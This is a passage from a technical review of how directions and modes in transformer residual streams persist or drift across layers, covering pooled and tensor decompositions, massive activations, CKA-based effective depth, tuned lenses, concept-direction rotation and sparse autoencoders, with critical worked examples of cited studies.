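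A pooled fit stacks the tables of all layers and finds one shared set of directions. Every direction then persists by construction, and only its coefficients can change. Pooling also gives more weight to layers whose rows have larger norms. If the norm grows by 5% per layer over 32 layers, the last eight layers contribute 57% of the sum of squares and the first eight contribute 5%. The basis therefore fits late layers best, and early layers may seem to need more directions than they would with their own basis. Scaling every layer to the same total variance corrects this. Subtracting each layer's own mean, rather than one mean for the whole stack, keeps differences between layer means from appearing as modes.

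Pooling can also hide the persistence of a mode whose direction changes across layers. The direction from the previous section rotates by 30 degrees per layer. A pooled fit over twelve layers represents it by two equally strong components, and the coefficient along each one shrinks and then grows again. A researcher who followed only one component would conclude that the mode had disappeared.

A tensor factorisation keeps tokens, channels and layers as three separate indices. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, survey the main forms. The canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition approximates the entry for token i, channel k and layer l as

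x(i, k, l) ≈ Σ cᵣ(i) · vᵣ(k) · aᵣ(l), summed over R terms.

Each term is a mode in the sense of the previous section, with a token profile, a direction and a layer profile. The directions do not have to be perpendicular, and an exact decomposition can be unique, apart from the order and scaling of its terms. The usual condition for uniqueness is that the k-ranks of the token profiles, the directions and the layer profiles add up to at least 2R + 2. The k-rank of a set of vectors is the largest k for which every choice of k vectors from the set is linearly independent.

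For two modes, the k-ranks must add up to at least 6. They do if the two modes' profiles are not proportional in any of the three kinds, because each k-rank is then 2. If both modes rise and fall together across layers, their layer profiles are proportional, the k-ranks add up to 5, and many other pairs of terms fit equally well. CP can therefore separate overlapping directions that SVD would blend, but in general only if the modes vary differently across layers.

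In CP, each term also keeps the same direction at every layer, because vᵣ has no layer index. CP represents the turning direction as two terms with the same token profile, so a repeated profile is a sign of drift. The individual directions of these terms are again not unique.

Tarasov and colleagues explain that finding the smallest R that gives an exact fit is computationally intractable in general, and that a best approximation may not exist for a fixed R. The Tucker decomposition is easier to fit. It uses separate sets of directions for tokens, channels and layers, and a small core tensor that gives the strength of each combination. However, the core can absorb any rotation of the channel directions, so the individual directions have no special meaning. The standard method takes the channel directions from an SVD of the uncentred pooled table, which brings back the bias towards layers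 with long rows.

### Pooled trajectories in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts also made a pooled fit to the 64 last-token states of every text, subtracting a single mean for the whole stack. Fewer components explained the same share of variance in later layers than in early ones. Pooled fits are biased towards late layers, which would produce at least some of this difference.

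The correlations described earlier between neighbouring states were higher across attention blocks than across feed-forward blocks, so attention changed the stream less. The steps between states grew with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model.

While correlations rose, mutual information fell sharply in the early layers. Mutual information measures any statistical dependence between two quantities, linear or not. For two jointly Gaussian quantities with correlation r, it equals −½ ln(1 − r²), so it would rise from 0.51 nats at a correlation of 0.8 to 1.16 at 0.95. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model moves from complex nonlinear relationships towards simpler linear ones, but the fall could also come from their estimator. Their published formula sums density values without multiplying by the size of a grid cell. If their code did the same, the result would shrink as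 activations spread out, and activations do grow over these layers.

They also plotted each channel's activation against its rate of change from state to state and counted the full turns in the curve. The average was 10.7, against about zero when they shuffled the layers, and they compare the curves to unstable periodic orbits. But any fluctuating quantity tends to circle clockwise in such a plot, because it moves right when its rate of change is positive and left when that rate is negative. Shuffling breaks this link, so a random walk is a better control. One with 64 states and independent Gaussian steps, with rates of change taken from neighbouring states, turns by about 64 degrees on average at each of 62 points, or about 11 full turns in total. Unrelated additions would therefore produce about the measured count.

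### The bottleneck and the displacement experiments

Fernando and Guitchounts also trained an autoencoder to compress each state into two numbers and rebuild all 4,096 channels from them. The average path through this two-dimensional space curved in the early layers and then straightened, with successive states farther and farther apart. Reconstruction improved with depth, with the largest gains just after the early layers.

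Depth alone could account for much of this. If the two numbers encoded only which of the 64 stages a state came from, and the decoder returned the average state for that stage, the path could still be smooth and the reconstruction could explain much of the pooled variance. Subtracting each stage's mean before training would show whether the two numbers contain information about the text.

Fernando and Guitchounts laid a grid over the plane of the first two pooled components. At a chosen layer, they replaced the states from a single prompt with those of a grid point and followed them through the next 12 blocks. States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the normal path, which they describe as possible self-correction. States displaced at layers 0 and 31 often ended up far from it. Their results show the strongest recovery in the middle layers, although their discussion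 places it in the lower ones.

Each displaced state contained the grid point's two coefficients and the average value in every other direction. This removed everything specific to the prompt outside the plane, so the state was unlike any the model normally produces. If Fernando and Guitchounts replaced only the last token's row, attention could also bring information back into it from the earlier rows, and the state would recover without any mechanism for correcting errors. They acknowledge that such jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes, and propose adding noise or swapping in activations from other texts.

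### Separating position from context

Pooled components do not come with an explanation of what causes them. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, instead separated two known causes by averaging. At each layer, they split the state at position t of text c into four parts:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t).

Here μ is the average of all states. The position part, pos(t), is the average state at position t across texts, minus μ. The context part, ctx(c), is the average state across positions in text c, minus μ. The remainder is what is left of each state after subtracting μ and both parts. They then applied SVD to the position part. The results below are for a collection of web texts, averaged across layers.

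| Model | Estimated rank of the position part | Its strength relative to the centred states | Cosine between position and context parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

BLOOM and Llama 2 handle position inside attention instead of adding a position vector to the embedding, which probably explains why their position parts are weaker. Song and Zhong describe the position and context parts as nearly perpendicular in general. Given their random baseline of about 0.1, this claim is convincing for GPT-2 and BERT but less so for BLOOM and Llama 2.

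The position part also stays low-rank on new kinds of data. Its estimated rank is 11.5 in GPT-2 on computer code, which is outside that model's training data, and 10.4 in BLOOM on random tokens. It therefore depends more on the model than on any particular text.

The positions form a similar smooth curve at most layers, and Song and Zhong argue that residual connections alone cannot explain this. In GPT-2, the states at layers 0 and 1 are nearly perpendicular, and the average norm grows more than a hundredfold over the network. The early position vectors are too small a part of the later states to produce the curve, so later layers must rebuild or reinforce it. This is evidence that the arrangement of positions persists, which CKA would detect, but it doesn't show that each position keeps its direction. The hundredfold growth is also far above the 4.3-fold growth reported earlier for GPT-2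 small, so the two measurements must differ in which layers they cover, how they treat the first token, or both.

The remainder is not negligible. Song and Zhong note that it includes information about specific tokens, so the part they studied least may contain much of what the model computes about individual words.

### A test with known subspaces

Nobody knows the correct modes of Llama 3.1 8B, so a variance method cannot be checked against them. It can be checked on the small transformers of Shai and colleagues, because theory predicts ten dimensions there, two for each of the five hidden processes. At the end of training, 11 directions captured 95% of the variance, while a representation of all the joint states would have needed 135.

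To find which directions belong to which process, Shai and colleagues generated sets of sequences in which one process varied and the other four stayed fixed, centred each set, and applied PCA. At the 95% threshold, the five processes needed 14 directions when counted separately and 12 when combined. The small difference indicates that they shared few directions. During training, the leading two components of each process became nearly perpendicular to those of the others, while the weaker components still overlapped.

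The token embeddings have about 12 strong directions. Each token combines one symbol from each process. Three of the processes have three symbols and take two dimensions each, and the other two have four symbols and take three dimensions each, for a total of 12. These directions identify the latest symbols, while the strong directions in the last layer track the processes' hidden states, which depend on the whole sequence so far. So the similar counts at the two ends of the network do not show that the same subspace persisted between them.

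In another experiment, Shai and colleagues randomly replaced some tokens. The best predictions then required information about how the processes were related, which ten dimensions could not hold. The models still used about ten dimensions early in training, and many later used more. So a small number of strong directions can be a stage of learning rather than the best solution to the task.

These models had only four layers and 120 channels in the main experiments, although wider ones gave similar results. The check supports using PCA when modes have similar strengths and lie at right angles, but in large language models the strengths are often not similar.

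### Massive activations

In a large model, the strongest direction may be almost unrelated to the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) credits Sun and colleagues (2024) with identifying massive activations, single values a thousand to a million times larger than typical ones. They appear in a few fixed channels, usually at the first token and sometimes at delimiters such as full stops. The original definition required an absolute value above 100. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) found that this threshold misses the same pattern in Pythia-14M, whose largest activations are well below 100 but still far above the rest.

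Almost any token produces a massive activation when it comes first in the text. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items (99.65%) do so, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. These maps push it towards a direction that triggers the massive activation. Most of the exceptions are rare characters whose embeddings barely changed during training.

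A feed-forward block then produces the spike. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace it to one channel in the block's input. When that channel's value is large enough (or small enough, in some models), the block's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of its second matrix, and those columns have large entries in the spiking channels. They found this mechanism in all six models they examined.

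Because fixed weights determine those columns, the spike points in nearly the same direction for every text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports such a direction at the first token, after the layer where the spike appears. Later blocks add much smaller vectors, which barely change the spike's direction. The direction therefore persists through the middle of the network, although it carries almost no information about the text.

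### How one row takes over the SVD

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one very long row must dominate the SVD. Let M be the squared length of the first row, and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let α be the share of R that lies along the first row's direction. Then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. The right-hand side is the sum of squared coefficients along the first row's direction, and σ₁² is the largest such sum over all directions, so it cannot be smaller.

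If a text has 1,000 tokens and the first row of its table is 310 times as long as each of the others, the ratio reported earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, then M is 96,100 and R is 999, measured in units of an ordinary row's squared length. Even if every other row is perpendicular to the first, the leading direction accounts for 99% of the sum of squares, and the effective rank of the table is at most 1.14. If the other 999 rows are perpendicular to each other, dropping the first row raises the effective rank to 999.

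In six models run on maths problems, the length of the first row and the entropy of the table (the logarithm of its effective rank) moved in opposite directions from layer to layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether one change causes the other in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first feed-forward block adds to the first token. The normalised entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

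They interpret the drop in entropy as a phase in which the middle layers compress their representations. The theorem supports a narrower claim, because it applies to a table that includes the first token and places no limit on how varied the other rows are. Showing that ordinary tokens become compressed would require finding the same drop without the first token's row.

### Channels that stand out at every layer

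A single channel can distort the result in a similar way. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, looked for unusual channels in the weights of pretrained models. For each layer, they measured how strongly the query, key and value matrices read from each channel and how strongly the attention output matrix writes to it, then flagged channels more than four standard deviations above the average.

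In LLaMA-1-7B, channel 3840 stands out in the output matrices of all 32 layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, channel 1512 does the same, and channel 2533 stands out in the query matrices of all 32 layers. Chance cannot explain this, because if the norms followed a Gaussian distribution, only about 0.13 of the 4,096 channels would pass the threshold in each matrix on average. Dewage and colleagues leave comparisons with shuffled weights and untrained models to future work, so it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from what the models learned.

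Large weights also do not prove that a channel's activations are large. A large query weight, for example, may only compensate for a small learned scale in the preceding normalisation. Showing that such a channel dominates the stream requires measuring its values there.

A dominant channel could have the same effect as the vector shared by every state in the previous section. Suppose one channel has the value 300 in every row, while the other 4,095 vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Without centring, the dominant channel accounts for 96% of the sum of squares (90,000 of 94,095). The stream therefore looks one-dimensional and perfectly persistent, even if all the other channels change from layer to layer.

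### Controls and what each one removes

The right correction depends on the cause. The table below gives the share of the sum of squares along the dominant direction in three cases. All three use 1,000-token texts and a residual stream with 4,096 channels, where the ordinary channels vary independently with unit variance.

| Source of the dominant direction | No control | Centred columns | First token dropped | Rows scaled to length one |
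|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row 310 times as long as the others | 99% | 99% | Under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One channel at 300 in every row | 96% | Under 0.1% | 96% | 96% |
| One channel at 300 in a tenth of rows, 0 elsewhere | 69% | 66% | 69% | 10% |

None of the three controls works in every case. Centring removes the constant channel but not the first-token spike. Dropping the first token removes that spike but leaves spikes at delimiters, which resemble the third row. Scaling the rows reduces both kinds of spike but does not remove a constant channel, so it is best combined with centring.

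Fernando and Guitchounts avoided the first-token spike by using only the last token of each text. But their texts came from a collection of Wikipedia articles, whose passages tend to end in a full stop or a line break, so many of those last tokens were probably delimiters.

Removing the top component works in all three cases, but it can also remove a real mode. In GPT-2, the position part has a relative strength of 0.84, and the top component may well come from it. It is safer to identify the component first by checking whether its coefficients are large only at the first token or a few delimiters, or whether its direction lies almost entirely in one channel. Reporting the result with and without the component shows how much the component affects it.

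These controls change only the analysis, and they do not imply that the spikes are useless. In the LLaMA3 8B experiment, preventing the spike also eliminated the model's attention sinks, which are tokens that attention heads weight heavily even though they lack meaning.

### High variance and use by the model

Even after these controls, a few components may explain most of the variance while the model's output also depends on others, because later weights can amplify weak directions. Suppose one coefficient has a standard deviation of 100 and the output weights multiply it by 0.01 in the difference between two candidate tokens' scores. It typically changes that difference by 1. A second coefficient with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 5 typically changes it by 5. Dropping the second direction loses 0.01% of the two directions' combined variance but most of their influence on the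 choice between the tokens.

A transformer scores each token by taking the dot product of the normalised final state and that token's output vector. Guda measured the angle between the predicted token's output vector and the main directions of variance in 18 models from 7 to 120 billion parameters. In the ten instruction-tuned models, the angle averaged 84 to 87 degrees across layers, depending on the prompts, and fell to 73 to 82 degrees by the last layer.

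At an angle of 84 degrees, the high-variance directions contain only about 1% of the output vector's squared length, so keeping only those directions would discard most of the direction used to score the predicted token. A random direction in 4,096 channels makes an angle of about 88 degrees with a four-dimensional subspace, so the measured directions are, if anything, slightly closer to the subspace than a random one would be. The angles alone therefore do not support Guda's suggestion that models keep most of their variation away from the output vector to protect the prediction.

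Guda also altered different parts of the stream while the models generated text. Changing the highest-variance directions outside the predicted token's direction affected the output immediately, and changing the next group affected it several tokens later. The remaining low-variance part was also necessary at every step. This shows that the leading directions are not sufficient, but it doesn't show that any particular weak direction matters, because the low-variance part has thousands of dimensions and includes whatever portion of the average state lies outside the leading directions. These results come from a single-author study.

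Dewage and colleagues ran another test, on the singular values of attention weight matrices rather than those of the stream. In Mistral-7B, setting the large singular values to zero reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, from 81% to 26%, where guessing gives 25%. In LLaMA-2-7B, they instead removed as many small singular values as there were large ones. Accuracy fell by only 5 percentage points on HellaSwag but by 13 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so the small values seemed considerably more important for MMLU.

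In LLaMA-3-8B, removing about 7,000 small singular values from the value matrices alone reduced MMLU accuracy from 66% to 25%, the level of guessing. Dewage and colleagues did not average over random selections of small values, so the exact size of this drop is uncertain.

Needing many components also doesn't imply that there are many underlying quantities, because a model may spread a few quantities over many components. Position is a single number, but Song and Zhong's position curves bend, so they take up about ten directions. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, found a similar gap in the outputs of attention heads in image models. In the last layer of one model, OpenCLIP-L, PCA took about 60 components to capture 99% of a typical head's variance. An estimator that allows for curvature by using distances between neighbouring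 points gave a dimension of about 19.

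## How directions drift and settle through depth

The arrangement of texts that CKA measures and the directions behind it can change independently. In recent models, the arrangement changes little with depth, while the direction that marks a single concept often turns by more than 60 degrees within one part of the network.

### Effective depth, step by step

Gahtan and colleagues condense the similarity of all layers into one number. For a model with L layers, the calculation runs as follows.

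1. Run 10,000 passages of educational web text through the model and average each passage's rows at every layer. This gives one table per layer, with one row per passage.
2. Compute the CKA of every pair of layers.
3. For each distance k, average the CKA of all pairs that lie k layers apart. Call the result ρ(k).
4. Compute the effective depth, D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), summing over k from 1 to L − 1.

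The last two steps make D equal to 1 divided by the average CKA over all ordered pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. There are L − k pairs at distance k, so the factor 1 − k/L gives every pair the same weight. D ranges from 1, when all layers arrange the passages identically and the average is 1, to L, when no two layers have anything in common and the average is 1/L.

For example, if four layers make orthogonal additions of equal size, the CKA of layers i and j is i/j, where i is the earlier layer. The six pairs have values of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4, which sum to 3. Counting each pair in both orders and adding the four self-pairings gives a total of 10. Dividing by 16, the maximum possible total, gives an average of 0.625. The effective depth is 1.6, which matches the formula 2L/(L + 1).

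The table compares sixteen models with this orthogonal reference.

| Models | Layers | Effective depth | Difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (five sizes) | 6 to 24 | 1.23 to 1.46 | 23 to 28% below |
| OLMo-2 (three sizes) | 16 to 40 | 1.12 to 1.18 | 40 to 41% below |
| Qwen3.5 (five sizes) | 24 to 64 | 1.08 to 1.34 | 32 to 44% below |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 24% below |
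| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 21% below |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.30 | 18% above |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the average CKA between layers is 0.68, while orthogonal additions would give 0.52. Massive activations affect these figures. When Gahtan and colleagues used only the second token's row from each passage, Llama's shortfall grew from 24% to 41%. All sixteen models fell below the reference when they removed the strongest principal component from each layer.

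### Why a low value does not mean unused layers

The orthogonal reference has an effective depth below two even though every layer adds something new, so an effective depth of 1.47 in a 32-layer model does not imply that about thirty layers do nothing. Only the shortfall against the reference needs explaining, and Gahtan and colleagues look for its cause by making the reference more realistic in stages.

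They first set the reference's update sizes to those measured in each model. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the expected effective depth to about 2.5, well above the measured value. Adding the initial state that all layers share made little difference in any model. Adding the measured similarity between different layers' updates then lowered Llama's expected value to about 1.06, below the measured one. The same reversal happened in all sixteen models, so correlated updates are more than enough to produce the shortfall. The last reference overestimates the shortfall because it uses only average similarities, so it can't show exactly how much of the shortfall comes from correlated updates.

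Two updates count as correlated here if they arrange the passages similarly relative to one another, even if they write to perpendicular directions. A layer with random weights acts roughly like a random projection of its input, and random projections into thousands of channels roughly preserve the distances between passages. Successive updates can therefore have a high CKA even in an untrained network.

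Gahtan and colleagues also measured nine of the models with random weights. The ratio of effective depth to layer count differed from that of the trained versions by at most 0.018, which they take as a sign that architecture largely sets the scale. But dividing by layer count hides some large differences in effective depth. Training raised it from about 1.1 to 1.5 in Llama-3.1-8B and lowered it from about 1.5 to 1.1 in Qwen3.5-2B.

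Pruning studies also conflict with the idea of unused layers. They find that 25 to 50% of layers can be removed without much harm, whereas taking effective depth literally would suggest removing about 95%. Gahtan and colleagues found that effective depth poorly ranks individual layers for pruning. In a small 12-layer model, they weakened the residual connection to see whether effective depth would rise. Mild weakening had no effect, and the only changes strong enough to raise effective depth substantially also broke training.

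The shortfall appears early in training. In OLMo-2-1B it was already about 40% after 21 billion tokens, and in the 13-billion-parameter version it stayed between 40 and 43% through 5 trillion tokens. But in Pythia-1.4B it shrank from 44% at 2 billion tokens to 26% at 300 billion. These measurements use CKA, so they don't show what happens to individual directions.

### Reading intermediate layers with a lens

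The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, tests whether an intermediate layer already uses the same directions as the output. It applies the model's final normalisation to a token's residual stream vector from that layer, then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. This gives the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing.

The lens usually shows little in early layers. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine 12-layer models of the GPT-2 small design from different random seeds. Five of the models were usable, and in those the lens's top token settled on the model's final prediction at layer 9.2 on average. At 39% of positions, it settled only at the last layer.

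A failed reading at layer 4 has two possible causes. The model may not have worked out the answer yet, or it may hold relevant information in directions that the output matrix does not read. The tuned lens, which Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, addresses the second possibility. It replaces h(l) with

A(l) · h(l) + b(l)

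before applying the final normalisation and the output matrix. Training fits a separate matrix A(l) and offset b(l) for each layer, so that the resulting prediction comes as close as possible to the model's final one. The model's own weights do not change. Intermediate predictions then improve steadily with depth.

If a layer needs this translation, its states differ systematically from the final ones, but that difference may not be drift. The offset b(l) could account for most of the translation. If later layers add the same vector to every state, b(l) can add that vector to the early states without turning any direction. A(l) may also just stretch some directions that later layers would have amplified.

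The learned translation can also perform computation that the model does only in later layers. Suppose layer 4 represents only that the current token is "New", and later layers work out that "York" is likely to follow. A tuned lens at layer 4 can learn to map the direction for "New" to the output vector for "York", and so predict the right token before the model has represented "York" anywhere. The success of a tuned lens therefore shows that the final prediction is linearly available from a layer, but not that the layer already represents the same content along a rotated direction. Fitting the offset alone, then a pure rotation, and then an unrestricted matrix would help to separate these cases.

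### Rotation and stretching of the leading directions

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, describe drift directly instead of correcting for it. They followed the last-token states of many short texts through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 channels, and extended the analysis to Llama and Mistral models. At each layer they found the leading directions by SVD. Their model for the passage from layer l to a later layer m is

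h(m) = U(m) · S · U(l)ᵀ · h(l) + noise.

U(l) holds the leading directions at layer l. Multiplying the state by the transpose of U(l) gives its coefficients along those directions. S multiplies each coefficient by the ratio of the matching singular values at the two layers, and U(m) places the results along the leading directions of layer m. For example, a text whose coefficient on the third direction is twice the typical size at layer 10 should have twice the typical size on the third direction at layer 15, even if that direction has changed. The noise term covers everything else and is modeled as Gaussian, with a variance that grows exponentially with depth.

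This is a precise version of the idea that coefficients persist while directions drift. However, the rotation and stretching turn the overall spread of the states at layer l into the spread at layer m even if texts have swapped coefficients with one another, so only the size of the noise for individual texts shows whether each text kept its own coefficients. The model also pairs directions by rank, so the rank swaps that complicate per-layer fits can make a perfectly preserved coefficient look like noise.

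### The path of a single concept

Leading directions usually don't correspond to named concepts, so when one drifts, it is hard to say what has changed. *Geometric Evolution Maps*, a single-author preprint by James Henry, starts from 17 named concepts, including negation, sentiment and deception, and studies them in 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. It replaces an earlier version that covered 23 models, and withdraws several of that version's claims.

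For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of passages written by language models, with each pair sharing a topic but differing in the concept. At each layer, the concept's direction is the average last-token state of one group minus that of the other, scaled to length one. Henry also measured how far apart the two groups are at each layer, relative to the spread within them, and divided the network into regions at the low points of this measure. A concept has 2.2 regions per model on average, and together they cover all layers.

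The cosine between a concept's direction at the first layer of a region and its direction at the last layer averages 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. The cosine is below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 model-concept pairs and below 0.1 in 15.4%. Model averages range from 0.10 in GPT-2 to 0.49 in Qwen2.5-3B.

Estimation error does not explain most of this turn. At the layer where the groups are furthest apart, two estimates of the direction from separate halves of the pairs have a cosine of about 0.97 in seven models, but only 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. Without this check, the unreliable estimates in Gemma-2-2B would have looked like extra drift. The directions at the two ends of a region are still related, since random directions would have an average absolute cosine of only 0.01 to 0.04.

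Two other features of the method probably exaggerate the rotation. A region begins where the groups are hard to tell apart, so its first direction is noisier than the 0.97 baseline suggests. The average also depends on where the region boundaries are drawn, because directions can turn further across wider regions (the correlation between width and cosine is −0.53).

### How far directions settle

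Henry describes directions as turning while a concept forms and then settling. The evidence for settling is weaker than the evidence for turning. The test measures the cosine between the direction at the end of a region and the direction at the next layer. Of 1,091 such comparisons, 493 compare the final layer with itself, so their cosine is always 1. The other 598 have an average cosine of 0.828, which corresponds to an angle of 34 degrees, and about half are above 0.85.

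Inside a region, the average step has a cosine of about 0.7, or a turn of 45 degrees. Directions turn less across a boundary, and less still deeper in the network, where the average cosine across a boundary rises from 0.81 after a concept's first region to 0.91 after its fourth. Henry did not compare settled directions with those at the final layer, and withdrew the earlier claim that they stay stable through the remaining depth.

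Concepts settle at different depths. In the 23 models for which Henry reports it, the boundary after the most prominent region falls on average at 63% of depth for specificity, 72% for sentiment, 90% for certainty and 91% for threat severity. These averages are high partly because every concept's last region ends at the final layer by definition.

### What the turning does to probes

If a direction is still turning where a researcher measures it, a probe from a later layer might work better. Henry tested this by removing the concept's direction from the stream and measuring how much separation remained between the two groups at the final layer. In 341 of 493 cases (69%), removing it just after a region reduced the separation more than removing it at the region's peak.

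But the layer after a region is almost always deeper than the region's peak, which leaves the model fewer layers to rebuild the concept. When Henry compared that layer with others at similar depth, its advantage held in only 263 of 493 cases (53%), close to chance. The benefit therefore seems to come from depth rather than settling.

The rotation hardly affects how well a probe performs if it is refitted at each layer. In six models, choosing the layer after a region instead of the peak changed the direction's score for ranking new passages by less than 0.01, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The confidence intervals for these changes included zero.

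The difference of averages is an imperfect probe. It scored 0.965, while logistic regression scored 0.998 on the same scale, with the gap concentrated in a few concepts such as authorization and causation. For those concepts, the measured direction may turn even if the direction a better probe would use does not.

A fixed direction could lose more of its effect with depth, but there is little data on this. In a pilot on sentiment in one Qwen model, steering with a single fixed direction had almost no effect in the deepest region, while directions estimated separately at each layer had the strongest effect. Henry treats this result as preliminary, and nobody independently checked whether the steered text stayed coherent.

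### A shared turn and a late answer

Oskin examined whether concept directions turn separately or together. In the five usable 12-layer models, a whole set of concept directions turned by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. Oskin estimated a single rotation from about 250,000 ordinary token states, without using the concepts, and applied it to the concept directions. The rotation explained 93% of their variation at the next layer, while assuming that they had not moved explained 76%. The 76% is high because the cosine of 29 degrees is 0.87, so an unmoved direction is still a fair prediction after one layer.

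A layer can produce such a turn just by adding to the stream. If it adds (−0.5y, 0.5x) to each row with coefficients (x, y), every row turns 27 degrees in the same direction and becomes 12% longer. Oskin describes each layer's output as approximately A·h for some matrix A. If A is symmetric, the layer mostly stretches directions without turning the whole set. The measured matrices were nearly as far from symmetric as random ones, so turning may be the default when training does nothing to prevent it.

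Later layers reach the final answer by adding new content, not through this rotation. Between layers 8 and 11, the best single rotation of the whole states explained only 38% of the change, and most of the later state was new content. The stream's norm also grew by a factor of 1.74, which a rotation cannot cause. Attention outputs stayed 75 to 96 degrees away from the final prediction at every layer. Feed-forward outputs were near 85 degrees from it through most of the network, then fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers.

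Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) propose a finer division into four stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*: early layers combine tokens into words and phrases, the next stage builds features, a third assembles candidate predictions, and the last layers sharpen the result. Their evidence includes experiments that delete a layer or swap two neighbours, which harms the model much less in the middle of the network than at its start. A swapped layer can only work if its inputs are represented in roughly the usual directions, so this suggests that drift over a single middle layer is usually small enough for the next layer to still work.

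### Relabelling or new computation

Drift may not change anything important. If the same rotation applies to every text, it only relabels the directions, and undoing it recovers the original coefficients. Oskin's shared rotation fits this interpretation well. A rotation estimated on one set of inputs kept 98 to 99% of its fit on another. Models trained from different seeds also represented concepts in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, with no difference in quality. Oskin also inserted fixed rotations into the stream before training, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached similar quality.

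The position of these directions relative to the output still matters. Oskin rotated the vectors that attention passes between tokens by 10 degrees towards the model's output directions. This raised the prediction error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. The difference almost vanished when each token kept its own rotated vector instead of mixing it with those of other tokens. Oskin concludes that the model keeps its intermediate work away from the output directions so that mixing tokens does not blur the prediction. The finding comes from a single-author preprint that tested one small architecture.

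A single concept's measured direction can also turn sharply because a later layer computes something new. Suppose an early layer has one direction for positive or negative wording and another for whether the sentence is negated. If only 10% of sentences are negated, wording matches sentiment 90% of the time, so the measured "sentiment" direction lies along the wording direction. A later layer then computes the true sentiment and writes it to a new direction at twice the strength. The measured direction turns by 68 degrees, close to Henry's average, even though the wording direction has not moved. No linear translation of the early state can give the correct sentiment for both negated and non-negated sentences, because sentiment depends on the combination of the two features.

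A concept's direction can turn without changing its coefficient along the old direction. If a concept has a coefficient of 1 along v and a layer adds 0.55 along a perpendicular direction, the direction that best separates the texts turns by 29 degrees. Because the coefficient along v is still 1, a fixed probe on v works as before, unlike in the earlier case of a pure rotation.

Removing an early direction can show whether a later one depends on it. Henry tested this in three models, on 42 combinations of model and concept that had several regions. In 37 of them, removing only the earlier directions reduced the separation in the last region. A companion analysis of 28 models found such dependence in only 17.6% of the testable pairs of regions, and Henry does not resolve the conflict.

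A more direct test would combine the two approaches by estimating a rotation from ordinary tokens, as Oskin did, and using it to map one of Henry's early concept directions to a later layer. If the result matched the later direction and each text kept its coefficient, the drift would be relabelling. The test would have to span several layers, because small errors add up. A fit of 93% per layer falls to 65% after six layers if each layer's unexplained part is independent of the rest.

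## Sparse feature dictionaries shared across layers

A mode is easiest to follow across layers when it represents one property of the text. SVD often blends several properties into one direction, and the concept directions in the previous section exist only for concepts that a researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions, called features, without labels, and it can find far more of them than the residual stream has dimensions. Estimates of how long a feature lasts range from a single layer to most of the network. Much of this variation comes from different criteria for treating two features as the same.

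### How an SAE separates overlapping features

An SAE turns a row h of the residual stream into a long list of activations z, then rebuilds the row from that list:

z = σ(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·z + b′

The columns of the matrix D are the feature directions, and b′ is a fixed offset. The dictionary is overcomplete, which means that it has more features than the stream has channels. In the basic version, training adjusts E, D and the offsets to minimise

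‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₙ),

averaged over many rows. The columns of D keep a length of one, so that training cannot evade the penalty by pairing tiny activations with long directions. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

The function σ sets most activations to zero, and three versions are common. ReLU sets negative values to zero. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features and makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero, with the threshold learned separately for each feature.

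The earlier example of three features in two channels shows why an SAE can succeed where SVD fails. Suppose the SAE uses the three feature directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), as both the rows of E and the columns of D, with no offsets. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, so the reconstruction is exact. The other two features work the same way. No linear map could give each feature its own output like this, because the three directions add up to zero, so a linear map's outputs for them would also add up to zero, whereas the SAE's add up to (1, 1, 1).

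When the second and third features are both active, the row is (−1, 0) and the activations are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The SAE activates the right two features, but at half their true strength. It can't represent the row as the first feature at strength −1, because activations are never negative. These errors stay small only if few overlapping features are active at once.

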